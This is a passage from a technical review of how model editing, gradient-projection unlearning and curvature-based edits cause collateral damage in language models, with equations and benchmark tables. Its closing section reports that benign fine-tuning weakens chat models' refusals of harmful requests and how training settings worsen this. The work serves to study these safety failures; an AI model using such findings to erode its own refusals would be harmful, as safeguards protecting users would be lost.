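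Nonlinearity enters in at least two places. First, AlphaEdit changes several layers (4 to 8 in Llama3-8B) but computes K₀ only once, before editing. Once the edits to layer 4 alter its outputs for old knowledge, the keys in layers 5 to 8 begin to differ from the ones the projector was built to protect. Sugawara and Okada give the same shift as a reason their own exact result holds only approximately when several layers change. Second, the layers above the edited ones may amplify the accumulated shifts as they produce an answer.

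The sudden collapse between 5,000 and 6,000 edits could come from such amplification, but it could also come from a steady linear drift. The score counts only top answers, so it can drop suddenly if many answers lose their lead at about the same time. The scaling test from the first section could help settle this. It would involve applying a tenth of the total weight change after 6,000 edits to the original model and checking whether the logits of unrelated answers shift by a tenth as much. None of these studies reports such a test, so the share of the damage that comes from nonlinearity in the later layers remains unknown.

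## Edits that pass the standard tests and still change behaviour

Papers on model editing usually report how often the new fact took effect, how often it survives rewording, and how often answers about unrelated facts stay the same (locality). None of these scores covers the model's other abilities, so an edit that does well on all three may look isolated and still change those abilities.

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), Gu, Xu and colleagues applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2, then tested the edited models on eight tasks unrelated to the edits, including arithmetic problems, summarization and sentiment analysis. Performance tended to fall as edits accumulated. With KN, which changes individual neurons linked to a fact, a single edit brought scores close to zero on every task. Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to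 updates that change the weights too much. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 10% of the entries in the edited matrix had moved by more than 17% of their original value. That share rose to 52% after 15 edits.

### Edit success under realistic generation

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edits work when a model answers questions as it would in ordinary use. They built QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three existing datasets and used six editing methods to correct the models' wrong answers. Single edits to Llama-2-7b-chat produced the right answer 38.5% of the time, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%. The gap came mainly from the change in evaluation rather than the new questions, since switching from the usual evaluation to realistic generation also cut average success on the older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5%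 to 55.7% on CounterFact.

Much of the gap comes from two practices in standard evaluation. The first is teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer after seeing the correct earlier tokens instead of its own. A model that starts its answer wrongly can still get credit for the rest. The second is truncation, which cuts the output to the length of the right answer. One edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which a truncated test would have marked correct because the right answer was "April 1st".

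Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, using prompts with a short task instruction, and measured separately the effects of removing teacher forcing and of letting the model stop by itself. Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1%, and that of WISE, which stores edits in a side memory, from 83.8% to 59.2%. Letting the model stop by itself lowered ROME's score from 78.3% to 55.6%, as judged by another language model. An unedited model may also keep generating text after a correct answer, so editing may not have caused all of the second drop.

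The results were much worse after 1,000 edits made one at a time. Success on QAEdit under realistic generation averaged 9.3%. FT-M, a fine-tuning method, reached 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%. Locality under realistic generation averaged 21.3%, so in this case the locality test did detect the damage. GRACE, which leaves the weights unchanged and stores edits in a separate codebook, had perfect locality but a success rate of about 2%.

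Tests of edit success also tend to leave out prompts on which the new answer would be wrong. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model gave the new answer on 98.2% of the edited CounterFact prompts, and on 69.4% of the same prompts with "not" added. On another dataset the figures were 77.5% and 6.2%, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the facts and prompts.

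### What a locality score leaves open

A locality test checks only a sample of prompts. If 100 randomly chosen prompts all keep their answers, up to about 3% of all such prompts could still have changed answers (at 95% confidence), and the result doesn't bound changes on other kinds of prompts. Averaging also hides where the failures are. A score of 98% could mean a few scattered errors, or the loss of every answer on a topic that makes up 2% of the prompts.

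As in the first section's example, the test also records only whether an answer still leads, not by how much. Suppose a model answers five unrelated questions, and the second column below shows the logit margin between each answer and its closest rival. An edit then halves every margin. The last two columns show what happens if the prompt also contains a passage that supports the rival answer and raises that answer's logit by 3.5.

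| Question | Before edit | After edit | Before edit, with passage | After edit, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −3 |

Locality is 100% because the edit changes no answers when the passage is absent. When the passage is present, the unedited model keeps its answers to three questions, while the edited model keeps only one. A tangent model can lose margin in the same way, so this effect doesn't require nonlinearity. A perfect locality score shows only that the edit didn't eliminate the margin of any tested answer.

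Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found large changes of this kind even though the scores stayed stable. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a single MEMIT batch and varied λ, the weight on preserving old facts, by a factor of 10,000. The table compares the usual locality score with the share of prompts on which the edited and unedited models had the same most likely next token.

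| λ | Locality score (%) | Same top token (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 0.015 |
| 15,000 (standard) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.431 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 0.552 |

At the standard setting, the top token changed on nearly a quarter of the prompts, but the locality score fell by only 1.6 points. The score misses most of these changes because it compares only the old and new answers, a weakness Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

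The choice of measure can change which method looks better. On zsRE, AlphaEdit scored slightly higher than MEMIT on teacher-forced accuracy (45.3% against 43.3%), but its top token matched the unedited model's on only 32.6% of prompts, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT. Part of the problem is that only about a third of the zsRE locality questions had a reference answer that agreed with the unedited model's output.

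Comparing top tokens has the opposite weakness, because it also counts harmless changes, such as starting an answer with "It" instead of "The". On zsRE, the gentlest setting changed the top token on 17% of prompts even though the KL divergence was only 0.046. The comparison detects changes in output well, but is less reliable for showing whether the model's knowledge changed.

### How edited models weigh evidence

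Many deployed models answer with the help of retrieved documents, and have to choose between a document and their own memory when the two disagree. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested whether edits change this choice for facts that nobody edited. The measure is a difference in log-probability:

M(q, c) = log P(y_alt | q, c) − log P(y_mem | q, c)

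Here q is a question, c is a passage placed in the prompt, y_mem is the answer the unedited model gives without a passage, and y_alt is a competing answer. M is positive if the model favours y_alt. Anand computed M before and after editing with q, c, y_mem and y_alt held fixed, so any difference in M comes from the weights.

The passage either matched the model's memorised answer or gave the competing answer, presented as a genuine update, a plain false claim, or a claim backed by unsupported authority. The edits came from CounterFact and shared no subject with the test questions. The main results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct use 174 facts that the unedited model answered correctly with high confidence under three prompt templates.

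A smaller spread in M across facts is not harmful in itself, because halving every value of M would change neither the model's decisions nor their order by confidence. Anand therefore also ranked decisions by the size of M and calculated, for every possible cutoff, the error rate when the model answers only the questions it is most confident about. The area under the resulting curve rises when confidence becomes a worse guide to which decisions are right. In the five-question example, the spread of M halves, but the most confident decision also switches from keeping the answer to question 1 to giving up the answer to question 5, which is a mistake if the passages are false.

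The table shows results after 1,000 edits. The spread is for plain false claims, relative to the unedited model.

| | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Relative spread | Rise in area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.75 | 9.80 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.50 | 9.90 | 0.978 | 0.005 |
| Conservative LoRA | 62.75 | 28.96 | 0.640 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.49 | 0.622 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 30.70 | 0.534 | 0.164 |

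Conservative LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged but reduced the spread by 36%. Error on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, while overall error rose by only about a third as much. The average shift in M would have been a poor summary because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Conservative LoRA typically made the model more stubborn (a median shift of −8.47) and MEMIT made it slightly more credulous (+1.69), but the area rose by about the same amount with both editors.

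In the noise control, random low-rank changes of matched size in the same layers did almost nothing, as expected from the high-dimensional argument in the first section. The edits did far more harm because their directions were not random. Even when Anand increased the noise until MMLU fell to 37.25%, the area rose by 0.088, less than under MEMIT.

The evidence that the harm to confidence ranking is separate from general damage is weaker for LoRA than for MEMIT. LoRA tripled the model's perplexity, and the strongest noise, which gave a similar perplexity of 25.97, harmed the confidence ranking nearly as much. A loss of general language ability that MMLU does not detect could therefore explain much of the LoRA result. It is a less likely explanation for the MEMIT result, because perplexity rose only to 11.49. The identical MMLU scores are also a coarse measure. All the scores are multiples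 of 0.25 points, which suggests a test of 400 questions, and the edited model may not have answered the same ones correctly.

Another control trained each edit towards a different fact's answer. With a more aggressive LoRA setting, 100 of these scrambled edits reduced the spread as much as real ones, so the training procedure caused the reduction, not the facts. Anand lists no such run for conservative LoRA. Whether the procedure or the facts caused the reduction matters for explaining it, but makes little difference for interference, because the change was unintended either way.

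The damage also appeared when the model wrote its own answers. Anand made the test deliberately hard by giving the model a correct, an outdated and an adversarial document for each question, and used the same retrieved documents before and after editing. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with conservative LoRA and to 45.4% with MEMIT. On Mistral-7B, conservative LoRA raised the area by 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047 for three orderings of the same edits, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

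MEMIT changed five layers. Applying any one of these changes alone left the spread at 97% to 103% of its original value, but applying all five together cut it to 62%. Nonlinearity could explain this, but so could a tangent model, because shifts from different layers can cancel or reinforce one another, so their effects on the spread do not add up. The changes in M for each fact do add up in a tangent model. Summing the five single-layer changes for each fact and comparing the total with the full edit would therefore test for nonlinearity directly. Anand saved the updates needed for this test but reports only the spreads.

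The most severe failures also did not show up in the standard scores. Of the five combinations of model and method that Anand ran with published hyperparameters, three fell to about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing: AlphaEdit on Qwen (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.25%) and aggressive LoRA on Mistral (21.25%). Edit success stayed at 1.00 and locality looked normal. The usual success test requires only that the model rank the new answer above the old one, which a broken model can still do. Anand estimated the key statistics for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from 20,000 samples instead of the published 100,000, which may have contributed to their failures.

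*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar collapse when AlphaEdit made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B. The model's average score on five ability benchmarks fell from 58.5% to 17.5%. The paper's success test, which used realistic generation, did show the failure, with a score of 32.2%. The good AlphaEdit results for Qwen2.5-3B in the previous section were for efficacy and specificity, so they deserve some caution.

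### Gentler edits and better tests

A defender of model editing could blame these failures on careless settings and weak tests, and there is good evidence for blaming the settings. When AlphaEdit made Anand's 1,000 edits to Qwen in batches of 200, the MMLU score stayed at 57.5%, but batches of 50 reduced it to 22.75%. Reordering the edits at the default batch size left it at 51.75%. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that a series of ROME edits increased the norm of the edited matrix by 317%, and that restricting each update to a few important dimensions preserved more than 70% of the model's general abilities.

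*Fine-tuning Done Right* makes the strongest case for better settings. Earlier fine-tuning baselines trained on each fact until the model learned it, then moved to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Cycling repeatedly through all the facts raised the success of AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, from 3.8% to 90.5% on 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With larger training batches and a better choice of layer, Yang and colleagues made 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B. Success was 99.8% under realistic generation, and average ability fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

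So developers can avoid collapse, at least when they can train on all the edits together. When new edits arrive, the method retrains on the accumulated set, which avoids much of the difficulty of sequential editing. But its success does not show that the edits are isolated, because the evaluation covers edit success, rewording and five ability benchmarks, with no locality score or test with conflicting documents. Anand's conservative LoRA, an attempt at gentler settings chosen for good edit success and locality, also kept its MMLU score.

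Gentler updates do not reliably reduce the smaller changes either. Gu and colleagues proposed RECT, which discards the entries of an update that are smallest relative to the weights they change. It preserved general abilities on most of their tasks, though not on sentiment analysis. In the 2026 locality study by Liu and colleagues, the edited model kept the unedited model's top token on 76.9% of CounterFact prompts with RECT and 76.8% with plain MEMIT. WISE reached 97.7%, but only 18.0% of its edits took effect.

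Better tests would have caught most of the failures described here. All three collapses were visible in MMLU scores, and perplexity would have given reason to doubt conservative LoRA. The damage from MEMIT on Qwen was harder to detect with these tests, because the MMLU score fell by about two points and perplexity rose modestly, while accuracy with conflicting documents fell by nearly 14 points.

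## Unlearning with gradients kept orthogonal to the data to be retained

Model editing replaces one answer with another, but unlearning usually has no replacement answer, so many methods use gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers a loss by moving the weights against its gradient. Gradient ascent instead moves them along g_f, the gradient of the loss on the forget set, until the model predicts that data badly. The procedure does not confine the damage to the forget set. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) reports that, on a benchmark built from books, a model's knowledge of the retain set dropped to near zero after a certain number of ascent steps.

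Most methods therefore raise the loss on the forget set and hold it down on the retain set at the same time. These aims can conflict, and the retain data then has to repair damage that the ascent has just done. Projection tries to avoid the damage in the first place. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, describe the basic rule, known as gradient surgery:

g′ = g_f − (g_r·g_f / g_r·g_r) g_r, θ ← θ + ηg′

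Here g_r is the gradient of the average loss on the retain set and η is the step size. The rule subtracts the part of the forget gradient that lies along g_r, which leaves g′ perpendicular to g_r. As the first section showed, being perpendicular to g_r matters more than being perpendicular to another update.

### What remains after the first-order effect

Expanding the retain loss around the current weights gives

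L_r(θ + ηg′) = L_r(θ) + η g_r·g′ + ½η² g′ᵀHg′ + …

where H is the Hessian of the retain loss. The first-order term is zero by construction, but the second-order term remains.

Suppose each step has length 0.01 and points along a direction in which the retain loss has curvature 10. One step raises the retain loss by ½ × 10 × 0.01² = 0.0005. A hundred independent increases of this size would sum to 0.05. But a hundred steps in the same direction move the weights by 1, which raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 1² = 5, a hundred times that sum.

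This can happen when the projection is fixed at the start, because it never removes a direction along which the retain loss was flat at the starting weights. After one step, the retain loss slopes upwards along the direction just taken, with a gradient of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so recomputing the retain gradient makes the next projection remove that direction from the update.

The same holds in many dimensions if the retain loss is quadratic and the weights start at its minimum. After a total change Δ, the gradient is HΔ. If a new step s is perpendicular to this gradient, then sᵀHΔ = 0, which removes the cross term that would make the increases in retain loss compound. The total increase is then the sum of the increases each step would cause on its own from the minimum, which is at most 0.05 in the example if no direction has a curvature above 10. Real methods estimate the gradient from small batches,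 so their check is less reliable.

Step size still matters because, for a given total distance, doubling it halves the number of steps but doubles the total increase in retain loss. Mandal and Gottwald report that projected ascent reduces over-forgetting but still needs careful tuning of the step size η to avoid catastrophic damage. Their method, UNO, trains on the retain set and adds a penalty on the squared cosine between the retain and forget gradients, g_r and g_f. The gradient of this penalty contains the Hessians of both losses, so UNO uses information about how the gradients change and moves the weights to where the two gradients conflict less.

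UNO stopped a small generator of handwritten digits from producing the digit 1 about 20 times faster than gradient surgery did. In a face generator whose original outputs were about 29% male, the target was to reduce that share to 2%. UNO reached the target in about five steps, while gradient surgery had not reached it after 659. However, the model unlearned with UNO later relearned male faces faster than a model trained only on the retain set.

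### Protecting single examples

Keeping an update orthogonal to the average retain gradient gives a well-trained model only weak protection. Training has brought that average close to zero, but the gradients of single examples can still be large and cancel out. Suppose two retained examples have the gradients (3, 0.1) and (−3, 0.1). Their average is (0, 0.1), so the update (0.1, 0) is orthogonal to it. To first order, this update raises the loss on one example by 0.3 and lowers it on the other by 0.3, so the average loss stays the same even though the model's behaviour on both examples changes. When the average gradient is nearly zero, its direction in a small batch is also mostly sampling noise, so the projection removes an almost arbitrary direction from the update.

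Gradients that cancel in the average still contribute to the second-order term. For losses on probabilities, the curvature of a well-fitted model's loss is roughly the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the examples, a version of the Fisher matrix that uses the true answers instead of the model's own. The second-order increase in loss from an update Δ is therefore about half the average of (gᵢ·Δ)², or 0.045 in the example. An update perpendicular to every example's gradient would avoid most of this increase as well as the first-order shifts.

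OrthoGrad, which Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, designed for small retain sets, works this way. At each step it draws a new batch of k retained examples and computes a separate gradient for each. A QR decomposition turns these into perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, q_k that span the same directions. The method then removes all of them from the forget gradient and adds some ordinary training on the retain batch, whose average gradient is ḡ_r:

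g′ = g_f − Σ (g_f·qᵢ) qᵢ

θ ← θ − η(αḡ_r − (1 − α)g′)

Only LoRA weights change, and α sets the balance between retaining and forgetting.

Shamsian and colleagues motivate the rule with an argument that does not assume the model is linear. It concerns the set of all weight settings at which each of N retained examples has its original loss. If the gradients of these N losses are linearly independent at every such setting, the set is a smooth surface with n − N dimensions, where n is the number of weights. At each point, the directions along the surface are exactly those perpendicular to all N gradients. Unlearning that followed the forget gradient along this surface would keep every retained loss unchanged, however far the weights moved.

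OrthoGrad only approximates such a path, because finite steps leave the surface and each step protects only the k examples in its batch. The surface also fixes only the loss on each example, so probability can still shift among the wrong answers.

The main experiment made Whisper-Tiny, a speech recognition model, forget one speaker. The table shows the percentage of test-set words that the model transcribed wrongly, averaged over five choices of speaker. GDR-GMA is an earlier method that projects average gradients.

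| Method | Test error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Projection against the average gradient | 29.4 | 14.1 |
| Projection against each example's gradient | 26.9 | 0.6 |
| Average gradient, LoRA only | 41.2 | 25.7 |
| Each example's gradient, LoRA only | 16.4 | 0.3 |
| Full OrthoGrad | 14.0 | 0.6 |
| GDR-GMA | 32.5 | 5.7 |

When all weights could change, protecting individual examples barely lowered the average error, but it made results far more consistent across speakers. Restricting the update to LoRA then cut the error from 26.9% to 16.4%, so orthogonality alone does not explain OrthoGrad's low error. Fine-tuning on the retain set without unlearning gave an error of 13.7%, nearly the same as the full method.

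OrthoGrad's advantage on images depended on what was to be forgotten. In one test, the goal was to make two ImageNet classifiers forget 5,000 random training images by lowering accuracy on those images to the level of test accuracy. On a vision transformer, test accuracy fell from 81.1% to 78.2% with OrthoGrad and to 75.5% with GDR-GMA. On the smaller ResNet-18, the two methods ended much closer, at 67.6% and 67.0%. OrthoGrad's composite score on ResNet-18 was still less than half of GDR-GMA's (lower is better), but nearly four-fifths of that difference came from bringing accuracy on the forgotten images closer to the target. For forgetting a whole class, SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the data being forgotten, scored better than OrthoGrad on both models.

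Shamsian and colleagues also trained a model on CIFAR-10 and drew the retain set from ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. Test accuracy fell from 82.0% to 68.4% after the model unlearned random images. Fine-tuning on the ImageNet pictures alone gave 67.8%, so the change in image source may explain much of the loss. OrthoGrad still did better than the other unlearning methods in this test.

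### Projection and the optimizer

Language-model training usually uses the Adam optimizer, which divides each component of the gradient by an estimate of its recent size. This rescaling can undo a projection. Suppose the retain gradient is (1, 1) and the projected forget gradient is (1, −1). The two are perpendicular, but if Adam shrinks the second component tenfold, the step becomes (1, −0.1). Its inner product with the retain gradient is then 0.9, so the step again affects the retain loss to first order.

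Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning (GU), by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, changes the meaning of "perpendicular" to account for this. It replaces the usual inner product uᵀv with uᵀMv, where M depends on the optimizer's scaling. With the gradients of a small retain batch as the columns of U, the projection is

P = I − U(UᵀMU)⁻¹UᵀM

GU applies P to the forget gradient of an existing unlearning method and adds the retain gradient as usual.

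Zhou and colleagues prove that the projected part of the update has no first-order effect on the retain loss, but the proof depends on how the retain gradient is defined. For any optimizer, an update Δ changes a retained loss ℓ by ∇ℓ·Δ to first order. The condition uᵀMΔ = 0 makes this change zero if u is the rescaled gradient M⁻¹∇ℓ, but generally not if u is the raw gradient ∇ℓ. The paper states its central proposition for raw gradients, so implementing it literally could remove the wrong component.

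They also bound what remains. Without the added retain gradient, the retain loss can rise by up to ½Lρ²‖Pg_f‖², where ρ is the step size and L limits the curvature. With it, the retain loss is sure to fall if

ρ < 2‖g_r‖² / (L(‖Pg_f‖² + ‖g_r‖²))

This limit becomes strict near a minimum. If L is 10, the projected forget gradient has length 1 and the retain gradient has length 0.01, then ρ must stay below about 0.00002. At the minimum itself, the retain gradient is zero, so no positive ρ satisfies the limit.

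GU starts at such a minimum. It builds U from the KL divergence between the outputs of the current and original models on retained text. Before the first step the two models are identical, so this divergence has a zero gradient on every example, and the projection has nothing to remove. Zhou and colleagues consider the zero gradient an advantage because it gives stable estimates. Once the weights have moved, the gradients point along directions that have begun to cause damage, so the projection can still keep that damage from compounding.

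In practice, GU often helps a great deal. In the TOFU benchmark, a model learns facts about 200 fictitious authors and then has to forget some of them. The extraction strength score measures how easily a tester can get the facts back out. When a 3-billion-weight Llama model had to forget 5% of the authors, adding GU to the SimNPO method raised extraction strength on the retained authors from 0.61 to 0.80, compared with 0.85 before unlearning, and lowered it on the forgotten authors from 0.25 to 0.11. But GU made the related NPO method slightly worse at both retaining and forgetting on the same test.

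The results were more mixed on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy in percent on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where unlearning should lower it, and on MMLU, where it should stay high. Random guessing would score about 25 on both.

| Method | Hazardous questions | With GU | MMLU | MMLU with GU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.5 | – | 58.5 | – |
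| Gradient difference | 24.2 | 23.8 | 47.7 | 49.4 |
| CEU | 24.6 | 24.6 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| NPO | 34.6 | 36.7 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| SimNPO | 41.9 | 41.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| WGA | 24.6 | 38.2 | 25.5 | 55.0 |

CEU ruined the model with or without GU, although on TOFU GU had prevented CEU from causing complete collapse. Adding GU to WGA preserved general ability but undid most of the forgetting. WGA alone may have scored low on hazardous questions because the whole model had collapsed, in which case there was little targeted forgetting to preserve.

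### Choosing directions by curvature

A projection treats all directions perpendicular to the retain gradients as equally safe, though their second-order costs can differ enormously. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning*, derive the cheapest update for a model at the minimum of its retain loss. Among all updates that raise the forget loss by γ to first order, the one that raises a quadratic retain loss least is

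δ = γ H⁻¹g_f / (g_fᵀH⁻¹g_f)

This is the formula that ROME uses to write a fact, with the Hessian in place of the key covariance.

Suppose the weights are at a minimum of the retain loss, which has curvatures of 10 and 0.1 in two directions, and the forget gradient is (1, 1). To raise the forget loss by 0.1, plain gradient ascent moves the weights by (0.05, 0.05), which raises the retain loss by about 0.0126. The curvature-weighted update moves them by about (0.001, 0.099) and raises the retain loss by about 0.0005. This step is 40% longer but increases the retain loss only 1/25 as much. Projecting out the retain gradient would not find this update, because that gradient is zero at the minimum.

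Huang and colleagues also calculate what retraining without the forget set would do. To first order, the loss on a retained example changes by

(|D_f| / |D_r|) ∇ℓᵀH⁻¹∇L_f

where |D_f| and |D_r| are the sizes of the forget and retain sets. This need not be zero. If the forgotten data helped the model with a retained example, a model that had never encountered that data would do worse on the example as well. A developer who wants to imitate retraining should therefore accept some changes that a projection would try to prevent.

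The method Huang and colleagues tested does not use the Hessian-weighted update. It confines each task's LoRA updates to a separate subspace, then projects the forget gradient away from three average retain gradients in turn. Projecting away from the second gradient can bring back a component along the first unless the two are perpendicular. OrthoGrad avoids this by making its vectors perpendicular first.

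The tests used a vision transformer with one set of LoRA weights shared across several tasks. On NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes, the model had to segment images and estimate depth and surface orientation, then forget 10% of the training images. Total deviation from the desired behaviour was 22.0% for the new method and 28.6% for OrthoGrad. When the model had to forget only the segmentation labels of those images, the deviation was 15.4% for the new method and 33.8% for OrthoGrad. On Pascal, where the tasks were image classification and object detection, full forgetting gave a deviation of 22.9% for the new method and 37.6% for OrthoGrad.

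The results depend heavily on which retained data the projection covers. In an ablation on NYUv2 that removed the constraints from other images with the same task, the deviation after full forgetting rose from 22.0% to 164.4%, and the segmentation score on retained images fell from 0.87 to 0.26. Forgetting how to segment some images apparently damages segmentation in general, which suggests that examples of one task share strong gradient directions. The ablation supports choosing the retain data carefully, but it does not test the curvature formula.

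### Knowledge in flat directions

Moving weights along directions of low curvature raises the loss only slightly on average, but it can destroy rarely used knowledge without changing that average much. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used such directions to remove memorized text. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* starts from earlier findings that the loss on a single memorized example is very sharp, so a small change in the right weights destroys the memory. But different examples are sharp in different directions. If one text in 10,000 has a curvature of 100 along some direction and the others have none, the average curvature there is only 0.01. By comparison, a mechanism used for every text, with a curvature of 1 each time, has an average curvature of 1.

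Their method approximates the Fisher matrix for a weight matrix W by combining two smaller matrices. One, A, is the covariance of the activations that enter W, and the other, G, is the covariance of the gradients at its output. With eigenvectors vⱼ of A and uᵢ of G, W can be written as

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

The estimated curvature for each component is the product of the two eigenvalues, λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps the components with the largest products, enough to make up a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. It doesn't require a list of texts to forget, although the researchers used some known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit and how strongly.

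Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens to estimate the curvature of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. At one layer, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to the other text. The edit suppressed recitation of untargeted passages far better than BalancedSubnet, a method that learns from examples which weights to remove, and it left perplexity lower.

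Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes editing a vision transformer that had been trained with some random labels. The edit reduced the share of false labels that the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on new images from 67% to 71.7%. The edited model gave the correct label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, up from 10.5%.

The edit also weakened some of the language model's useful abilities. Accuracy on pure memorization tasks fell to between 3% and 16% of its original level, as intended, and logical reasoning held steady or improved slightly. But the model got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a text to consult, though it could still look facts up in a supplied text. In one word problem, it reasoned correctly and then made a mistake in the final calculation. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual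 recall rely on specialised directions that few texts use, whether or not the model has memorized the particular question.

This may also be a problem for the curvature-weighted update, because multiplying by H⁻¹ steers changes towards those flat directions. AlphaEdit has a similar bias because it keeps the directions in which the covariance of a layer's inputs is small.

### Damage outside the retain set

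A retain set is much smaller than the 20 million tokens used for Goodfire's edit, so it leaves out even more. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. For instance, if the forget set explained how to mix two substances into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. They then removed any question whose answer was in the forget set.

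The table shows results for four unlearning methods. The first three were applied to Mistral-7B, with 50 harmful texts as the forget set and the TruthfulQA questions as the retain set. RMU was applied to Zephyr-7B and disrupts the model's internal activations on texts about biological hazards. The last column gives the share of answers to the neighbouring questions that another language model rated 1 out of 10, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. No answers scored that low before unlearning.

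| Method | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) | Neighbouring questions failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 53.5 | 51.2 | 38.5 |
| GAKL | 53.5 | 51.6 | 75.2 |
| NPOGD | 53.5 | 53.6 | 31.7 |
| RMU | 58.5 | 57.4 | 45.7 |

MMLU scores hardly changed, and the first three models improved on TruthfulQA, the data they had been trained to retain. But the RMU model could no longer give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. None of these methods projects gradients, but a projection would also protect only what its retain batches contain and anything that shares their gradient directions.

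Ko and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to find failures on more distant topics. Between 82% and 99% of the resulting questions produced answers rated 1. These figures do not measure how often ordinary questions cause failures, because the search kept only questions that had already caused one. They show that a model with a nearly unchanged MMLU score can have hundreds of such failures.

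Adding the holes to the retain set did not fix them permanently. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU unlearning three times, each time replacing most of the retain set with questions from the latest search. The failure rate on neighbouring questions went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then to 65.2% and 27.6%. Each new search still found questions on which at least 87% of the answers were rated 1. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on the known holes eliminated the failures on neighbouring questions, but harmful answers returned in 10% of cases with one training objective and 90% with another.

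*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) finds that unlearning is especially likely to damage retained examples that correlate strongly with the forget set. Its method first removes the forget set's influence while protecting less related examples, then uses gradient projection to restore performance on the closely related ones. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in models that handle both images and text, the interaction between an image and a question can cause further loss of retained knowledge.

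*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that overlap causes the damage. Wybitul and colleagues trained six language models with 254 million weights on the same Wikipedia articles. For a share of training that varied between models from none to all, biology articles could update only a small group of weights in each layer. The larger this share, the more the model's internal representations of biology differed from those of other subjects. They then made every model forget biology and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting.

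With two of the three unlearning methods, the models with the best-separated representations lost about four times less performance on the retained subjects than the ordinarily trained model. With the third method they lost 1.3 times less, and the error ranges overlapped. This fits the linear account, in which side effects grow with overlap, but Wybitul and colleagues measured how well separated the representations were, not the gradients. Their training procedure also concentrated biology in particular weights, which could itself make biology easier to remove. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology and were absent from the retain set, lost more performance than the retained subjects.

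## Benign fine-tuning that weakens refusals: the case for curvature

In unlearning, the developer specifies the behaviour to keep by choosing a retain set. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no retain set. Someone who trains a chat model on maths problems wants it to keep refusing harmful requests, but the training data contains no harmful requests or refusals, so there seems to be no reason for the refusals to change.

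Refusals often weaken even when the fine-tuning data is benign. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models for one pass over Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that led to a harmful reply rose from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Llama run used the officially recommended learning rate and batch size. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 19.7%, but with 1,000 examples it was still 22.1%.

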